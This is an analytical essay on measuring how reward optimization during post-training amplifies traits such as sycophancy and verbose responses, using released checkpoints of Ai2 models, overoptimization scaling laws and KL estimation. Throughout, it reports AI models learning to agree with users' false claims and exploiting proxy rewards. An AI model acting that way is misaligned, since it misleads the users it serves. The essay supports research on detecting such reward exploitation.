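# Released Post-Training Checkpoints as Dose-Response Evidence of Reward Exploitation

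## What is a dose-response test, and why apply it to a model's training?

A dose-response test measures how an effect changes as exposure to its suspected cause increases. Epidemiologists use such tests to study tobacco and industrial dust. Researchers who study large language models apply the same reasoning, treating the amount of optimization a model has undergone as the exposure and some trait of its answers as the effect. They often choose sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when the user is wrong. If sycophancy grows with more optimization, the training may be rewarding it by mistake.

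The test needs several copies of one model, called checkpoints, saved at different points in its training. Most developers publish only the last checkpoint or none, but a few publish the series.

### From base model to assistant

A language model begins as a base model, which learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes one recipe in full, for models that the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1. The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses to prompts. Next comes preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better response in each pair marked. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program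 checks the model's answer to, say, a mathematics problem, and the model receives a reward only if the answer is correct.

Preference tuning comes in two main forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second model, the reward model, to people's choices between responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no reward model and instead raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one in each pair, so the pairs take the place of a reward. Tülu 3 uses DPO. The order of stages also varies. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes inside models, includes one model, Apertus 1.5, that went through reinforcement learning before DPO.

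A policy is a model viewed as a rule that gives every possible response a probability. The reference policy is the model a training run starts from, and researchers measure the trained model's drift against it. For DPO, the reference policy is normally the SFT checkpoint. Researchers usually measure drift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the trained model and the reference policy give every response the same probability and grows as their outputs diverge. The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes. The gold reward is a better measure of what the designers wanted, such as the careful judgement of many people, but it is usually too expensive to use at every step.

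### The overoptimization curve

Researchers had often noticed that a model trained too long against a reward model gets worse, but human labels were too expensive for anyone to measure the effect carefully. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

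The proxy score kept rising with KL. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of KL, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score under reinforcement learning with

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α governs the early climb, β governs how fast the climb decays, and R is zero for the untrained policy. A little calculus puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). At about 2.7 times that distance the gold score is back where it began, and everything the proxy has gained is illusory. (The formula fails very close to the origin, where it implies an infinite slope.)

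They also tried best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With this method, the gold score follows d(α − βd). They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, a much harder test than fitting data they had already seen. Training the proxy on more labelled data gave better gold scores and a smaller gap between proxy and gold scores. A larger language model gained less from the optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

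Overoptimization occurs when further gains in the proxy reward leave the gold reward flat or lower it. Some papers, such as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), use the word only for a decline in the gold reward. The effect also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgments of the responses as a rough measure of the gold reward.

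A flawed reward can strengthen a trait well before the curve's well-known downturn. Gao and colleagues analyze the case in which the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, well-behaved noise. Gains in the proxy are then split between the gold reward and the noise in proportion to their variances, so the gold score keeps rising, but more slowly than the proxy. A model may therefore be improving overall while it also acquires an unwanted trait.

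The curve cannot show what that something is, because both its axes are aggregates. Length is the best-documented candidate. *RRM* (2024) points out that if 80% of the winning responses in the preference data are longer than the losing ones, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) cites earlier findings that reward scores correlate strongly with length and that responses tend to get longer after reinforcement learning.

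*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a theory of when to expect sycophancy to grow. It starts from the standard RLHF objective, which is to maximize reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from the reference policy. Let λ be the pressure, so a large λ means a weak penalty. The ideal solution multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by e^(λr), where r is that response's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. A trait therefore becomes more frequent exactly when it correlates positively with e^(λr) among the reference policy's own responses. For small λ, the change in frequency is roughly λ times the covariance of trait and reward.

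Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim in 20% of its responses, and the reward model gives each agreeing response one point and each correction none. The rate of agreement rises to 40% at λ = 1, 65% at λ = 2 and 83% at λ = 3. If the model had never agreed with false claims, the rate would stay at zero under any pressure. Shapira and colleagues stress that pressure amplifies a bias in the reward rather than creating one.

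They also show that the rise need not be steady. When rewards vary a lot within each group of responses, a few sycophantic responses with extreme scores can dominate at high pressure and reverse a trend that held at low pressure. Anyone who treats a smooth rise as the sign of reward exploitation is therefore assuming that rewards vary fairly little within each group.

### What epidemiologists learned about gradients

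In *The Environment and Disease*, a January 1965 address to the Royal Society of Medicine, the medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed nine viewpoints for judging whether an association is causal. The fifth was the "biological gradient", or dose-response curve, which he illustrated with smoking. Among doctors, annual deaths from lung cancer per 1,000 were 0.07 for non-smokers, 0.57 for those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for 15 to 24, and 2.27 for 25 or more. A simple difference between smokers and non-smokers could be due to some other habit that smokers share. To explain the gradient, that habit would also have to increase with the number of cigarettes smoked, and Hill thought a factor so closely tied to smoking would be easy to detect.

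Bradford Hill did not think a dose-response gradient could settle whether a relationship is causal. He wrote that none of his nine viewpoints "can bring indisputable evidence" for or against causation, and he did not require any of them.

Rothman and Greenland (2005) argue in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* that a steadily rising association is neither necessary nor sufficient for a causal relation. DES, a synthetic oestrogen, causes a vaginal cancer, yet the data show a single jump in risk with no further rise, possibly because every dose doctors gave was already large enough for the full effect. Conversely, the frequency of Down syndrome rises with birth order, but birth order doesn't cause it. Mothers are older when they have later children, and the risk depends on maternal age.

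Other epidemiologists have added to both lists. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* cites inhaled corticosteroids, which presumably improve lung function in asthma even though studies have found no dose-response relation. In *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020) conclude that gradients may matter less than people suppose, because confounding easily produces them.

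A dose-response curve is most useful when rival explanations predict different shapes in advance. The example in Rothman and Greenland that best fits the problem of language models is oestrogen therapy and cancer of the womb lining. Women on the therapy were diagnosed at a much higher rate. One theory was that oestrogen caused the cancer, which predicted more risk with more use. A competing theory was that oestrogen caused bleeding, which sent women to a doctor, who then found cancers that would otherwise have been found later. Since the bleeding starts soon after the therapy does, this theory predicted the highest risk among short-term users. Among recent users, the association was the same whether they had taken oestrogen for a long or a short time, which ruled out the detection theory for all but a small fraction of cases.

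### Four explanations and the curves they predict

A trait in a released chat model can come from at least four kinds of sources. These overlap in practice, but each should produce a different pattern when researchers measure the trait at successive checkpoints.

| Explanation | How the trait arises | Predicted pattern across checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Reward exploitation | Responses with the trait earn extra proxy reward, although the designers did not want it | Steady growth with optimization pressure |
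| Deliberate choice | The developer adds data meant to teach the trait | A jump at the stage with the targeted data, then a plateau |
| Inheritance | The base model already has the trait, or a teacher model whose outputs serve as training data has it | Presence from the start |
| Side effect | The trait accompanies longer answers or greater capability | Growth that vanishes once length or accuracy is held fixed |

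Each of these patterns has more than one possible explanation. The theory of Shapira and colleagues predicts steady growth in anything that the reward favours, and a trait that the developer rewards on purpose also grows with dose. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), for instance, runs that emphasized certain values and runs that suppressed them diverged in sycophancy over 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The curve doesn't show whether a change was intended, so calling a trait exploitation requires separate evidence of what the designers wanted.

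A jump followed by a plateau is no better evidence of intention. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, another Allen Institute model, abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO, then held steady through RLVR. They found no overt example of the behaviour in the preference pairs, though the jump looks like the effect of targeted data. They trace the increase to the teacher models that wrote the responses.

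A jump between two checkpoints may also be a gradual change that looks sudden because nobody measured the model in between. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) tracks a harmful behaviour in the earlier OLMo 2 through checkpoints saved during DPO, where it emerges gradually. That study traces undesirable behaviours to training data, so a gradual rise within a run does not rule out the data as the cause either.

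The easiest pattern to interpret is probably a weakness that is present from the start. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested whether OLMo 3 gives less credence to sources with fabricated statistics. The model scored 0.02 after SFT and only 0.06 after the last round of reinforcement learning, where zero means it makes no distinction. The later stages are unlikely to have caused this weakness, because it was already fully present after SFT. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about sycophancy in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. In three model families, the SFT checkpoint already had at least 92% of the preference-tuned checkpoint's sycophancy score.

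It can be hard to tell where a trait started, though. A trait that is weak in the base model and strong after SFT may come from a teacher model that wrote the SFT examples, and the teacher may have acquired it by exploiting a reward in its own training. Flat curves in the student rule out the student's later stages as the source, but they aren't evidence about how the teacher was trained.

The side-effect explanation parallels the example of birth rank and maternal age, because almost everything about a model changes along the same sequence of checkpoints. In the largest Tülu 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, the average score across ordinary benchmarks rose from 76.3 after SFT to 79.0 after DPO and 80.0 after RLVR, so any trait that tracks capability will show a gradient too. This can affect measures of sycophancy. If a test counts how often a model gives up a correct answer under pressure,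 a model that improves has more correct answers to give up, and some of the new ones may be less stable. Blank and colleagues hold initial accuracy fixed by using 1,000 questions that every model in their study answers correctly at first.

Length is harder to control for. Longer answers may accompany a trait without contributing to it, in which case comparing answers of equal length removes a distortion. But writing longer answers is also a well-known way to exploit a reward, and if training has made answers more flattering by making them longer, the same comparison removes part of the effect under study. The adjusted curve cannot show which of these is happening.

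### Why the final weights are not enough

A single released chat model gives one measurement at one dose, which is consistent with every pattern in the table. Comparing the final models of several developers doesn't give a dose-response curve either, because those models differ in base model, data and size as well as in how heavily their developers optimized them. Yang and colleagues say they could not have compared training stages with only the final weights.

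Comparing checkpoints from one model removes the differences between developers. These can be stage checkpoints or step checkpoints. A stage checkpoint is the model at the end of SFT, DPO or RLVR. Lambert and colleagues published these for Tülu 3 at all three of its sizes. They show at which stage a trait appears, but each stage brings new data and a new objective, so the series is more like three different drugs taken in succession than three doses of one. A step checkpoint comes from inside a single run, where the objective stays the same and the number of updates grows, which is much closer to Hill's example of cigarettes. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports the release of all intermediate checkpoints as well as the final model of each stage, so outsiders can look for a gradient within a run as well as between stages.

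## Which models publish their post-training checkpoints, and how finely?

Most of the checkpoint series that outsiders can study come from one developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of post-training and language varieties, lists ten series downloaded in late September and early October 2026. Nine are Ai2's, and the tenth is Zephyr, an older chat model that a Hugging Face team built on Mistral 7B. The newest entry is Olmo 3.1. The list is one team's selection and may be incomplete, but it gives little sign that other developers started releasing such series in 2026.

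This concentration weakens any claim that a trait grows "across several families". OLMo 2 uses the Tülu 3 recipe with modest changes (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025), and Olmo 3 reuses prompts from both. If sycophancy grows in all three, their common data could be the reason.

The table gives the main families, with sizes in billions of parameters (B).

| Family | Sizes | Published checkpoints | What preference tuning favours | What reinforcement learning rewards |
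|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 8B, 70B, 405B | SFT, DPO, final; one 8B reward model for all sizes | Responses that a language model rated highest | Correct maths answers, satisfied constraints |
| Tülu 3.1 | 8B | New final model, trained from Tülu 3's DPO checkpoint | As Tülu 3 | As Tülu 3, with a different algorithm |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | SFT, DPO, final; an extra RLVR checkpoint at 1B | Responses that GPT-4o rated highest | As Tülu 3 |
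| Olmo 3 and 3.1 Think | 7B, 32B | SFT, DPO, final; step checkpoints | A 32B model's responses over a 0.6B model's | Maths, code, constraints, two judged chat scores |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 Instruct | 7B, 32B | SFT, DPO, final; step checkpoints at 7B | The same kind of pairs, plus pairs that GPT-4.1 judged | As Think |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 RL-Zero | 7B | Base, final; intermediate checkpoints for each domain | No such stage | Maths, code, constraints or chat alone, or a mix |
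| SmolLM3 | 3B | Mid-training, SFT, preference-tuned | A larger model's responses over a smaller one's | No such stage |

Hugging Face's SmolLM3 can provide evidence about preference tuning but not about reinforcement learning. Its preference data closely resemble Olmo 3's. Nathan Lambert writes in his post on *Olmo 3* that Ai2 converged on a method very similar to Hugging Face's.

A few other developers have released only stage checkpoints. Zephyr has an SFT and a DPO model. InternLM2, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has chat models from before and after RLHF, and DeepSeekMath has separate instruction-tuned and reinforcement-learned models. InternLM2 and DeepSeekMath both used a learned reward model in reinforcement learning, which makes them relevant to this question despite their age. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade applies reinforcement learning to one domain after another, so its stages differ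 in task as well as in dose.

### Doses within a run

Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 Think* describes step checkpoints named in the form step_XXXX and shows how to load step_1375 for the 7B model. A copy of the 7B Instruct card on the site of FriendliAI, a hosting company, uses step_300 as its example. The Think card doesn't give the interval between checkpoints, so researchers have to run a short command from the card that lists every saved version to find out how many doses they have. Many won't need to, because they only compare stages. For example, *Answering in the User's Variety* loads the default version of each model, even for Olmo 3, which has step checkpoints.

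For the RL-Zero series, Ai2 applied reinforcement learning directly to the Olmo 3 base model, without SFT or DPO first. It did separate runs for mathematics, code, instruction constraints and general chat, and one run that mixed them. According to Ai2's collection page for these models, *olmo 3 post training*, each domain has intermediate checkpoints. A trait that grows during these runs cannot have come from SFT examples or preference pairs. It could still originate in the base model, because Ai2 deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in the last part of that model's training.

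Ai2 started Instruct SFT from the Think SFT model, rather than from the base model, because this raised benchmark scores. *Answering in the User's Variety* lists the Instruct SFT checkpoint directly after the 7B base model, but the step between them spans two rounds of fine-tuning, Think SFT on about 45 billion tokens and then Instruct SFT on 3.4 billion. A trait that seems to arise in Instruct SFT may therefore have arisen during Think SFT, while the model was learning to reason at length.

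After the first reinforcement learning run on OLMo 2 13B, Ai2 found that the model's mathematics scores were lower than those of an earlier development version, so it did a second run on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and a third on MATH, a set of competition problems. This gives three checkpoints after DPO, each with more total training than the last. They are not three doses of the same training, because the training problems changed each time and the KL penalty was 0.1 in the first and third runs but 0.03 in the second.

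### What the reinforcement learning stages reward

For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues assembled about 30,000 prompts: 7,473 from GSM8K, 7,500 from MATH, and 14,973 instructions with a constraint that a program can test, such as a minimum length. For the mathematics problems, a correct final answer earns 10 points. A response that reaches the length limit without ending loses 10 points. Nothing else in the response affects the reward, apart from the usual penalty for diverging from the reference policy.

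Ai2 released a reward model with Tülu 3 but used it in reinforcement learning only to initialize the value model, the part of the PPO algorithm that estimates how much reward a response is likely to earn. Lambert and colleagues tried adding the reward model's score to the program's, but left it out because the results were noisier. Scoring Tülu 3's checkpoints with the released reward model therefore doesn't measure what reinforcement learning maximized. The scores are more informative about the DPO stage, because Lambert and colleagues trained the reward model on the 8B model's preference pairs.

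OLMo 2 keeps these rewards. Its 7B and 13B models use PPO, while the 1B and 32B models use GRPO. GRPO draws several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average, so it needs no value model. Tülu 3.1 also switched from PPO to GRPO.

*Olmo 3* uses a much broader reward. Its mathematics and constraint checks resemble the earlier ones, and its code check runs the model's program against test cases. General chat responses often can't be verified, so another language model, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, scores them from 0 to 1. For some prompts this judge compares the response with a reference answer, and for others it assesses quality without one. Chat makes up about 20% of the reinforcement learning prompts for Think and 29% for Instruct.

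Qwen3 32B, the judge, also wrote the preferred responses in many of Olmo 3's DPO pairs. If it scores writing that resembles its own higher, the two stages push the model's style in the same direction, and growth during both would not be two independent pieces of evidence.

### Why judged rewards are the likelier source of style exploitation

If two responses reach the correct answer and one begins by praising the question, an answer checker gives both the same reward. A judge that reads the whole response may score the one with praise higher, and training will then amplify even a slight preference. In Shapira and colleagues' terms, a trait grows when it covaries with reward. With a checker, a stylistic habit covaries with reward only if it tends to accompany correct answers, but a judge can reward the habit itself.

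Response length is a real example of this risk. The Olmo 3 team found that language-model judges tend to prefer longer responses. In a fifth of their GPT-judged preference pairs, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than the rejected one. They therefore limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data. The pairs they built without a judge, by preferring the larger model's response, had a similar bias, so removing the judge is not enough to remove the bias.

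Training with answer checkers also has side effects. Between DPO and the final model, OLMo 2 32B improved on GSM8K, MATH and instruction constraints, the three things its reward targeted, but its safety score fell from 91.9 to 85.9, even though no checker rewarded unsafe answers. When the Olmo 3 team trained a model on instruction constraints alone, its score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares chat responses, fell as its constraint score rose. Training on the full mixture prevented this, which the team credits to the judge used in that training. The judge may therefore help keep responses readable even though it also rewards flattery.

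These recipes do yield a prediction. In Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, a judge influences the preference pairs but not reinforcement learning, so traits that exploit a judge's taste should grow mainly during DPO. AlpacaEval scores, a crude measure of what judges like, fit this:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 405B | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 16.9 | 44.1 | 42.8 |
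| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |

Olmo 3 does not fit the pattern, because its reinforcement learning includes a judge and its score still fell slightly. AlpacaEval corrects for length and also responds to real improvements, so the table shows where in training the scores changed, but not whether any of the change is exploitation.

### The final model is not the highest dose

Developers rarely release the last checkpoint of a run. Lambert and colleagues evaluated Tülu 3 every 100 steps of reinforcement learning, or every 40 for the 70B model. At all three sizes, they released a checkpoint from before the end of the run. They chose the 8B checkpoint for its results on MATH and instruction constraints. Some of their other 8B runs scored higher on GSM8K, up to 89.4% compared with 87.6% for the released model, but tended to do worse elsewhere. In their earlier experiments with weaker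 KL penalties, average scores fell as the model drifted further from its starting point.

This removes the highest doses from a dose-response study. If exploitation sets in late, the developer has discarded the checkpoints that would show it, and a flat exploitation rate from DPO to the final model may mean only that the final model comes from a point before exploitation began.

Ai2 selected Olmo 3 checkpoints using criteria closer to the traits themselves. For the Instruct model, it ran reinforcement learning from two DPO candidates, one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but made a better impression in conversation. It then chose among the resulting checkpoints by average score, response length and a "vibe test", an informal trial meant to catch undesirable behaviour that benchmarks miss. A conspicuously long-winded or fawning checkpoint would have been unlikely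 to become the final model. Ai2 also tuned the amount of preference data, because some scores stopped improving or fell beyond roughly 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, so the dose at the DPO checkpoint was selected too.

Two later releases continue training from an earlier "final" model. Ai2 made Olmo 3.1 Think 32B by extending the reinforcement learning of Olmo 3 Think 32B, and its score on IFBench, a test of unfamiliar instruction constraints, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. The first release was evidently far from the limit of what training on that reward could achieve. Despite its name, *Olmo 3.1 7B Think* comes from a group at TU Darmstadt. They trained Ai2's final 7B model for another 1,850 steps on the same data with the same recipe, and report better instruction following and safety, with roughly unchanged reasoning. The model was a control for another that was trained for the same number of steps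 but with added logic problems, so comparing the two also helps separate the effect of more training from that of new data.

Olmo 3.1 RL-Zero is a new run with a longer response limit and a change in how training handles cut-off responses. It differs from its predecessor in more than the number of steps, so the version numbers can't be used to compare dose.

### Reruns that save more checkpoints

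Because Ai2 publishes its data and code, others can repeat a training stage and save checkpoints more often. cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* repeats the first 100 steps of SFT for the 32B Think model, in the original data order, with checkpoints at steps 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. Its purpose is to find when the model starts to remark that it may be being tested. At about 4 million tokens a step, the 100 steps cover roughly the first 1% of the stage. Continuing the run would not exactly reproduce Ai2's SFT checkpoint, because that checkpoint averages the weights of two runs with different learning rates.

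OpenEuroLLM, a European project for open language models, has repeated the whole Think SFT stage for OLMo 3 7B. *OLMo-3-7B-Think-SFT Training Checkpoints* provides 20 checkpoints over 42,856 steps, spaced more closely early on, when the model changes fastest. The project had a language model judge both its result and Ai2's on two chat benchmarks. This comparison is reasonable evidence of similar overall quality, but two models that a judge rates equally could still differ in a trait such as sycophancy. A companion release, *OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT Training Checkpoints*, covers the shorter Instruct stage with checkpoints at steps 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 3,252.

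SFT has no reward to exploit, so these series cannot show reward exploitation, but they are useful for comparison. If a trait also climbs steadily through SFT, a steady climb during reinforcement learning is weaker evidence that the reward caused it. The OLMo 2 checkpoints in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* show preference tuning in similar detail, and that stage does have a preference signal to exploit.

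Repeating a reinforcement learning run can be affordable. The final run for Tülu 3 8B took 65 hours on 8 GPUs, which would cost about $1,040 at the $2 per GPU-hour that the Olmo 3 team uses for its own estimates. A rerun could keep every checkpoint, including those past the point where Lambert and colleagues stopped. Olmo 3's 7B Think run was larger and needed about a week on five multi-GPU machines, even after Ai2 had made its software much faster. A rerun would not recover the discarded checkpoints, however. Tülu 3 generates responses and updates the model at the same time, which makes runs hard to reproduce exactly, so the model could develop a trait earlier or later in a second run than in the first.

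## How is the dose measured?

Stage names and step counts come with the checkpoints. The two other common measures of dose, KL from the reference policy and the gain in proxy reward, must be computed, and the choices made in computing them can change the result a good deal.

| Measure | What a researcher needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Stage order | The names of the checkpoints | The change of objective and data, and how much training each stage involved |
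| RL steps | Step checkpoints from one run | Learning rate, batch size, and how far each step moved the model |
| KL from the reference policy | Both checkpoints and a set of prompts | Whether the movement had anything to do with the reward |
| Proxy reward gained | The reward function used in training | Any change that doesn't affect the score |

### Stages and steps

The order of the training stages puts the checkpoints in sequence but doesn't show how large each dose was. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) lists what each stage of Olmo 3 7B Think trained on: about 2.3 million examples in SFT, 200,000 preference pairs in DPO and 105,000 prompts in reinforcement learning. The dose shrinks from stage to stage if measured in examples, but it is zero throughout SFT if measured as exposure to a reward.

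Changing the training objective can also reverse the effect of similar data. *Olmo 3* reports that further SFT on reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B made the model worse, while DPO on pairs contrasting such traces with those of a much weaker model improved it.

Within one reinforcement learning run, a later step is always a higher dose, but step counts are a poor guide to how much higher, or to how doses compare across runs. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained Pythia models, an open family in several sizes, to write summaries, replacing the usual KL penalty with a bonus for varied output. The model with 1 billion parameters soon overoptimized at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but at 10⁻⁷ it trained stably and beat its SFT starting point. The same number of steps is therefore a different dose at each learning rate.

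Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, which would make the square root of KL roughly proportional to steps. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning has no KL penalty, so its step numbers might be a fair measure of dose without conversion. But Çağatan and Akgün saw KL grow about linearly in two of their three model sizes, so it would be safer to estimate KL at a few points along the run.

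Two details of Olmo 3's algorithm also affect the dose per step. First, it discards any group of responses that all earned the same reward, because such a group provides no training signal, and replaces it with another. As the model improves, prompts it always gets right drop out, so late steps train on a different mix of prompts from early ones. Second, it keeps reward differences within a group at their original size, whereas standard GRPO rescales them. A 0.1 difference in the chat judge's scores therefore produces a tenth of the difference in advantage between a correct answer and a wrong one. The same thousand steps may apply strong pressure towards correct answers and very little towards a style the judge slightly prefers.

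### KL between two released checkpoints

For a prompt x, let π(y | x) be the later checkpoint's probability of giving response y, and π_ref(y | x) the reference policy's. The KL divergence is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where the sum runs over every possible response. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Researchers usually report the average over a set of prompts.

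There are infinitely many possible responses, so nobody can compute the sum exactly. The usual method, described in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025), is to draw responses from the later checkpoint, compute each response's log-probability under both models, and average the differences. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so each model only has to process each finished response once.

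The method needs the DPO checkpoint and the final model, but nothing else from the training run. Anyone with both can estimate how far Olmo 3 moved between them, even without a KL penalty in training. Ai2 says it dropped the penalty because doing so allows freer updates and did not cause over-optimization or unstable training.

The simple average is noisy. Suppose the reference policy agrees with a user's false claim in 20% of its responses and the later checkpoint in 29%, with no other difference between them. The true KL is then 0.024 nats. Each agreeing response adds about 0.38 to the total and each correction subtracts about 0.12. About 40% of the time, a sample of ten contains two or fewer agreeing responses, and the estimate is negative even though KL cannot be.

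A common remedy adds a correction term that averages zero and keeps every contribution non-negative, but Amini and colleagues found that its variance can be unbounded. They propose calculating the exact KL for the next token at each position in a sampled response, then adding up these values. This is possible because both models already give a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The resulting estimate is correct on average and never has a higher variance than the simple method. They compared GPT-2, an early language model, before and after tuning towards positive film reviews, and the new estimates were the most stable of those they tried. Released checkpoints from one family normally share a vocabulary, so the method should carry over easily.

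Estimating KL requires samples from the later model's full distribution. Karouzos and colleagues generated text at a temperature of 0.6 and cut off the least likely tokens, which is sensible for studying typical output. Reusing those responses to estimate KL would bias the result, because they over-represent the model's more likely outputs.

The choice of prompts matters more. Reinforcement learning on mathematics may change a model's solutions a lot but its conversation hardly at all. KL on the training prompts measures how much the model changed on the tasks it was rewarded for, while KL on ordinary questions measures how much of that change carried over. Either can serve as the dose, but readers can't interpret it unless the study says which prompts it used.

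Length matters too, because KL adds up over tokens. A drift of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens and 100 nats over a reasoning trace of 10,000. Dividing by length makes Think and Instruct models easier to compare, but the theory of reward optimization applies to whole responses. If training makes responses longer, KL per response rises even when the drift per token stays the same. In a Think model, the trace counts towards KL, while a test of sycophancy may score only the final answer. The KL for trace and answer together is an upper bound on the KL for the answer alone, which is very hard to compute because so many different traces can lead to the same answer.

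Finally, the measured dose depends on the reference model. For Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the natural reference is the DPO model. Researchers who want one scale for the whole of post-training may prefer to measure everything from the base model, but KL compares only the two endpoints, so it would miss changes that one stage makes and a later stage reverses. For example, Olmo 3's Instruct SFT began from the Think SFT model, and Karouzos and colleagues found that it restored some of the variety that Think SFT had removed. KL values for separate stages also can't simply be added, because KL from SFT to DPO plus KL from DPO to the final model doesn't in general equal KL from SFT to the final model.

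The base model is also an awkward reference because KL measured from it partly reflects learning the chat format. Ai2 removed the format's special markers from the instruction data used to train the base model because the model had started to print them in its answers, so the base model's probabilities for those markers mean very little.

### How a trait responds in the ideal case

In the idealized account of RLHF, the trained policy is the reference policy reweighted by reward:

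π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) e^(λr(y)) / Z(λ),

where λ is again the pressure and Z(λ) makes the probabilities sum to one. Let g(y) be 1 if the response shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's rate is then the average of g under π_λ.

When λ rises slightly, the logarithm of π_λ(y) changes at the rate r(y) minus the current average reward, because the derivative of log Z(λ) is that average. Responses with above-average reward gain probability and the others lose it. Multiplying by g(y) and averaging gives

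d(rate)/dλ = E[g·r] − E[g]·E[r] = Cov(g, r),

with all the averages taken under π_λ. At every level of pressure, then, the trait grows at a rate equal to its covariance with reward among the responses the model currently gives.

Shapira and colleagues prove this as a lemma. Their main condition for amplification, a positive correlation with e^(λr), compares only the start and end of the path. At higher pressure, the covariance may change sign along the path, and the rate can then peak and fall but still end above its starting value.

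For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the reward gap, where p is the trait's current rate and the gap is the average reward of responses with the trait minus that of responses without it. The sign of the gap determines whether the trait becomes more or less common. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%, so a curve that flattens near 100% is not evidence that responses with the trait have stopped earning more reward.

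Take again the trait that starts at 20%, and let it earn one extra unit of reward.

| λ | Rate of the trait | KL (nats) | Gain in rate ÷ √KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | – |
| 0.5 | 29% | 0.024 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.109 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.474 | 0.65 |

The last column barely changes, so the gain is nearly proportional to the square root of KL. At low pressure, the gain is proportional to λ, while KL is about λ² times half the variance of the reward, so doubling λ doubles the gain but quadruples KL. A plot of the trait against KL itself will therefore climb steeply and then level off, which readers may mistake for saturation even though each unit of pressure still has about the same effect.

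The square root also follows from a more general argument. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* models the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any positive number t, an inequality from information theory limits the average gain of a policy with a KL of K to K/t + tσ²/2. The limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The proof doesn't depend on the method used to find the policy, so it covers trained models as well as ideal ones.

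The same reasoning applies to a trait that is either present or absent, whose rate cannot change by more than √(KL/2). In the example, a KL of 0.109 allows a change of at most 23 percentage points, and the trait's rate rises by 20. Conversely, a change of 20 points requires a KL of at least 0.08 nats on the prompts where it occurs. A large change in the trait therefore forces KL up regardless of its cause, which makes it risky to measure trait and dose on the same prompts. Measuring KL on a separate set of prompts avoids this problem.

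Shapira and colleagues also checked whether the gap in reward between agreeing with users and correcting them predicts whether sycophancy rises or falls. For each question in a set where the user suggests a wrong answer, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Under best-of-n sampling, sycophancy rose with n on those prompts and fell on the others, so an average over all the prompts could stay flat while the model became more sycophantic on about a third of them and less on the rest.

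Because the model was instructed to agree or to correct, its responses aren't a natural sample from the reference policy. The measured gap therefore only approximates the one in the formula, but it still predicted the direction of change.

### Why equal KL need not mean equal pressure

Even in the ideal case, the KL that a given λ produces depends on how much reward varies among the model's responses. If one model's rewards have twice the standard deviation of another's, the same low pressure produces about four times the KL.

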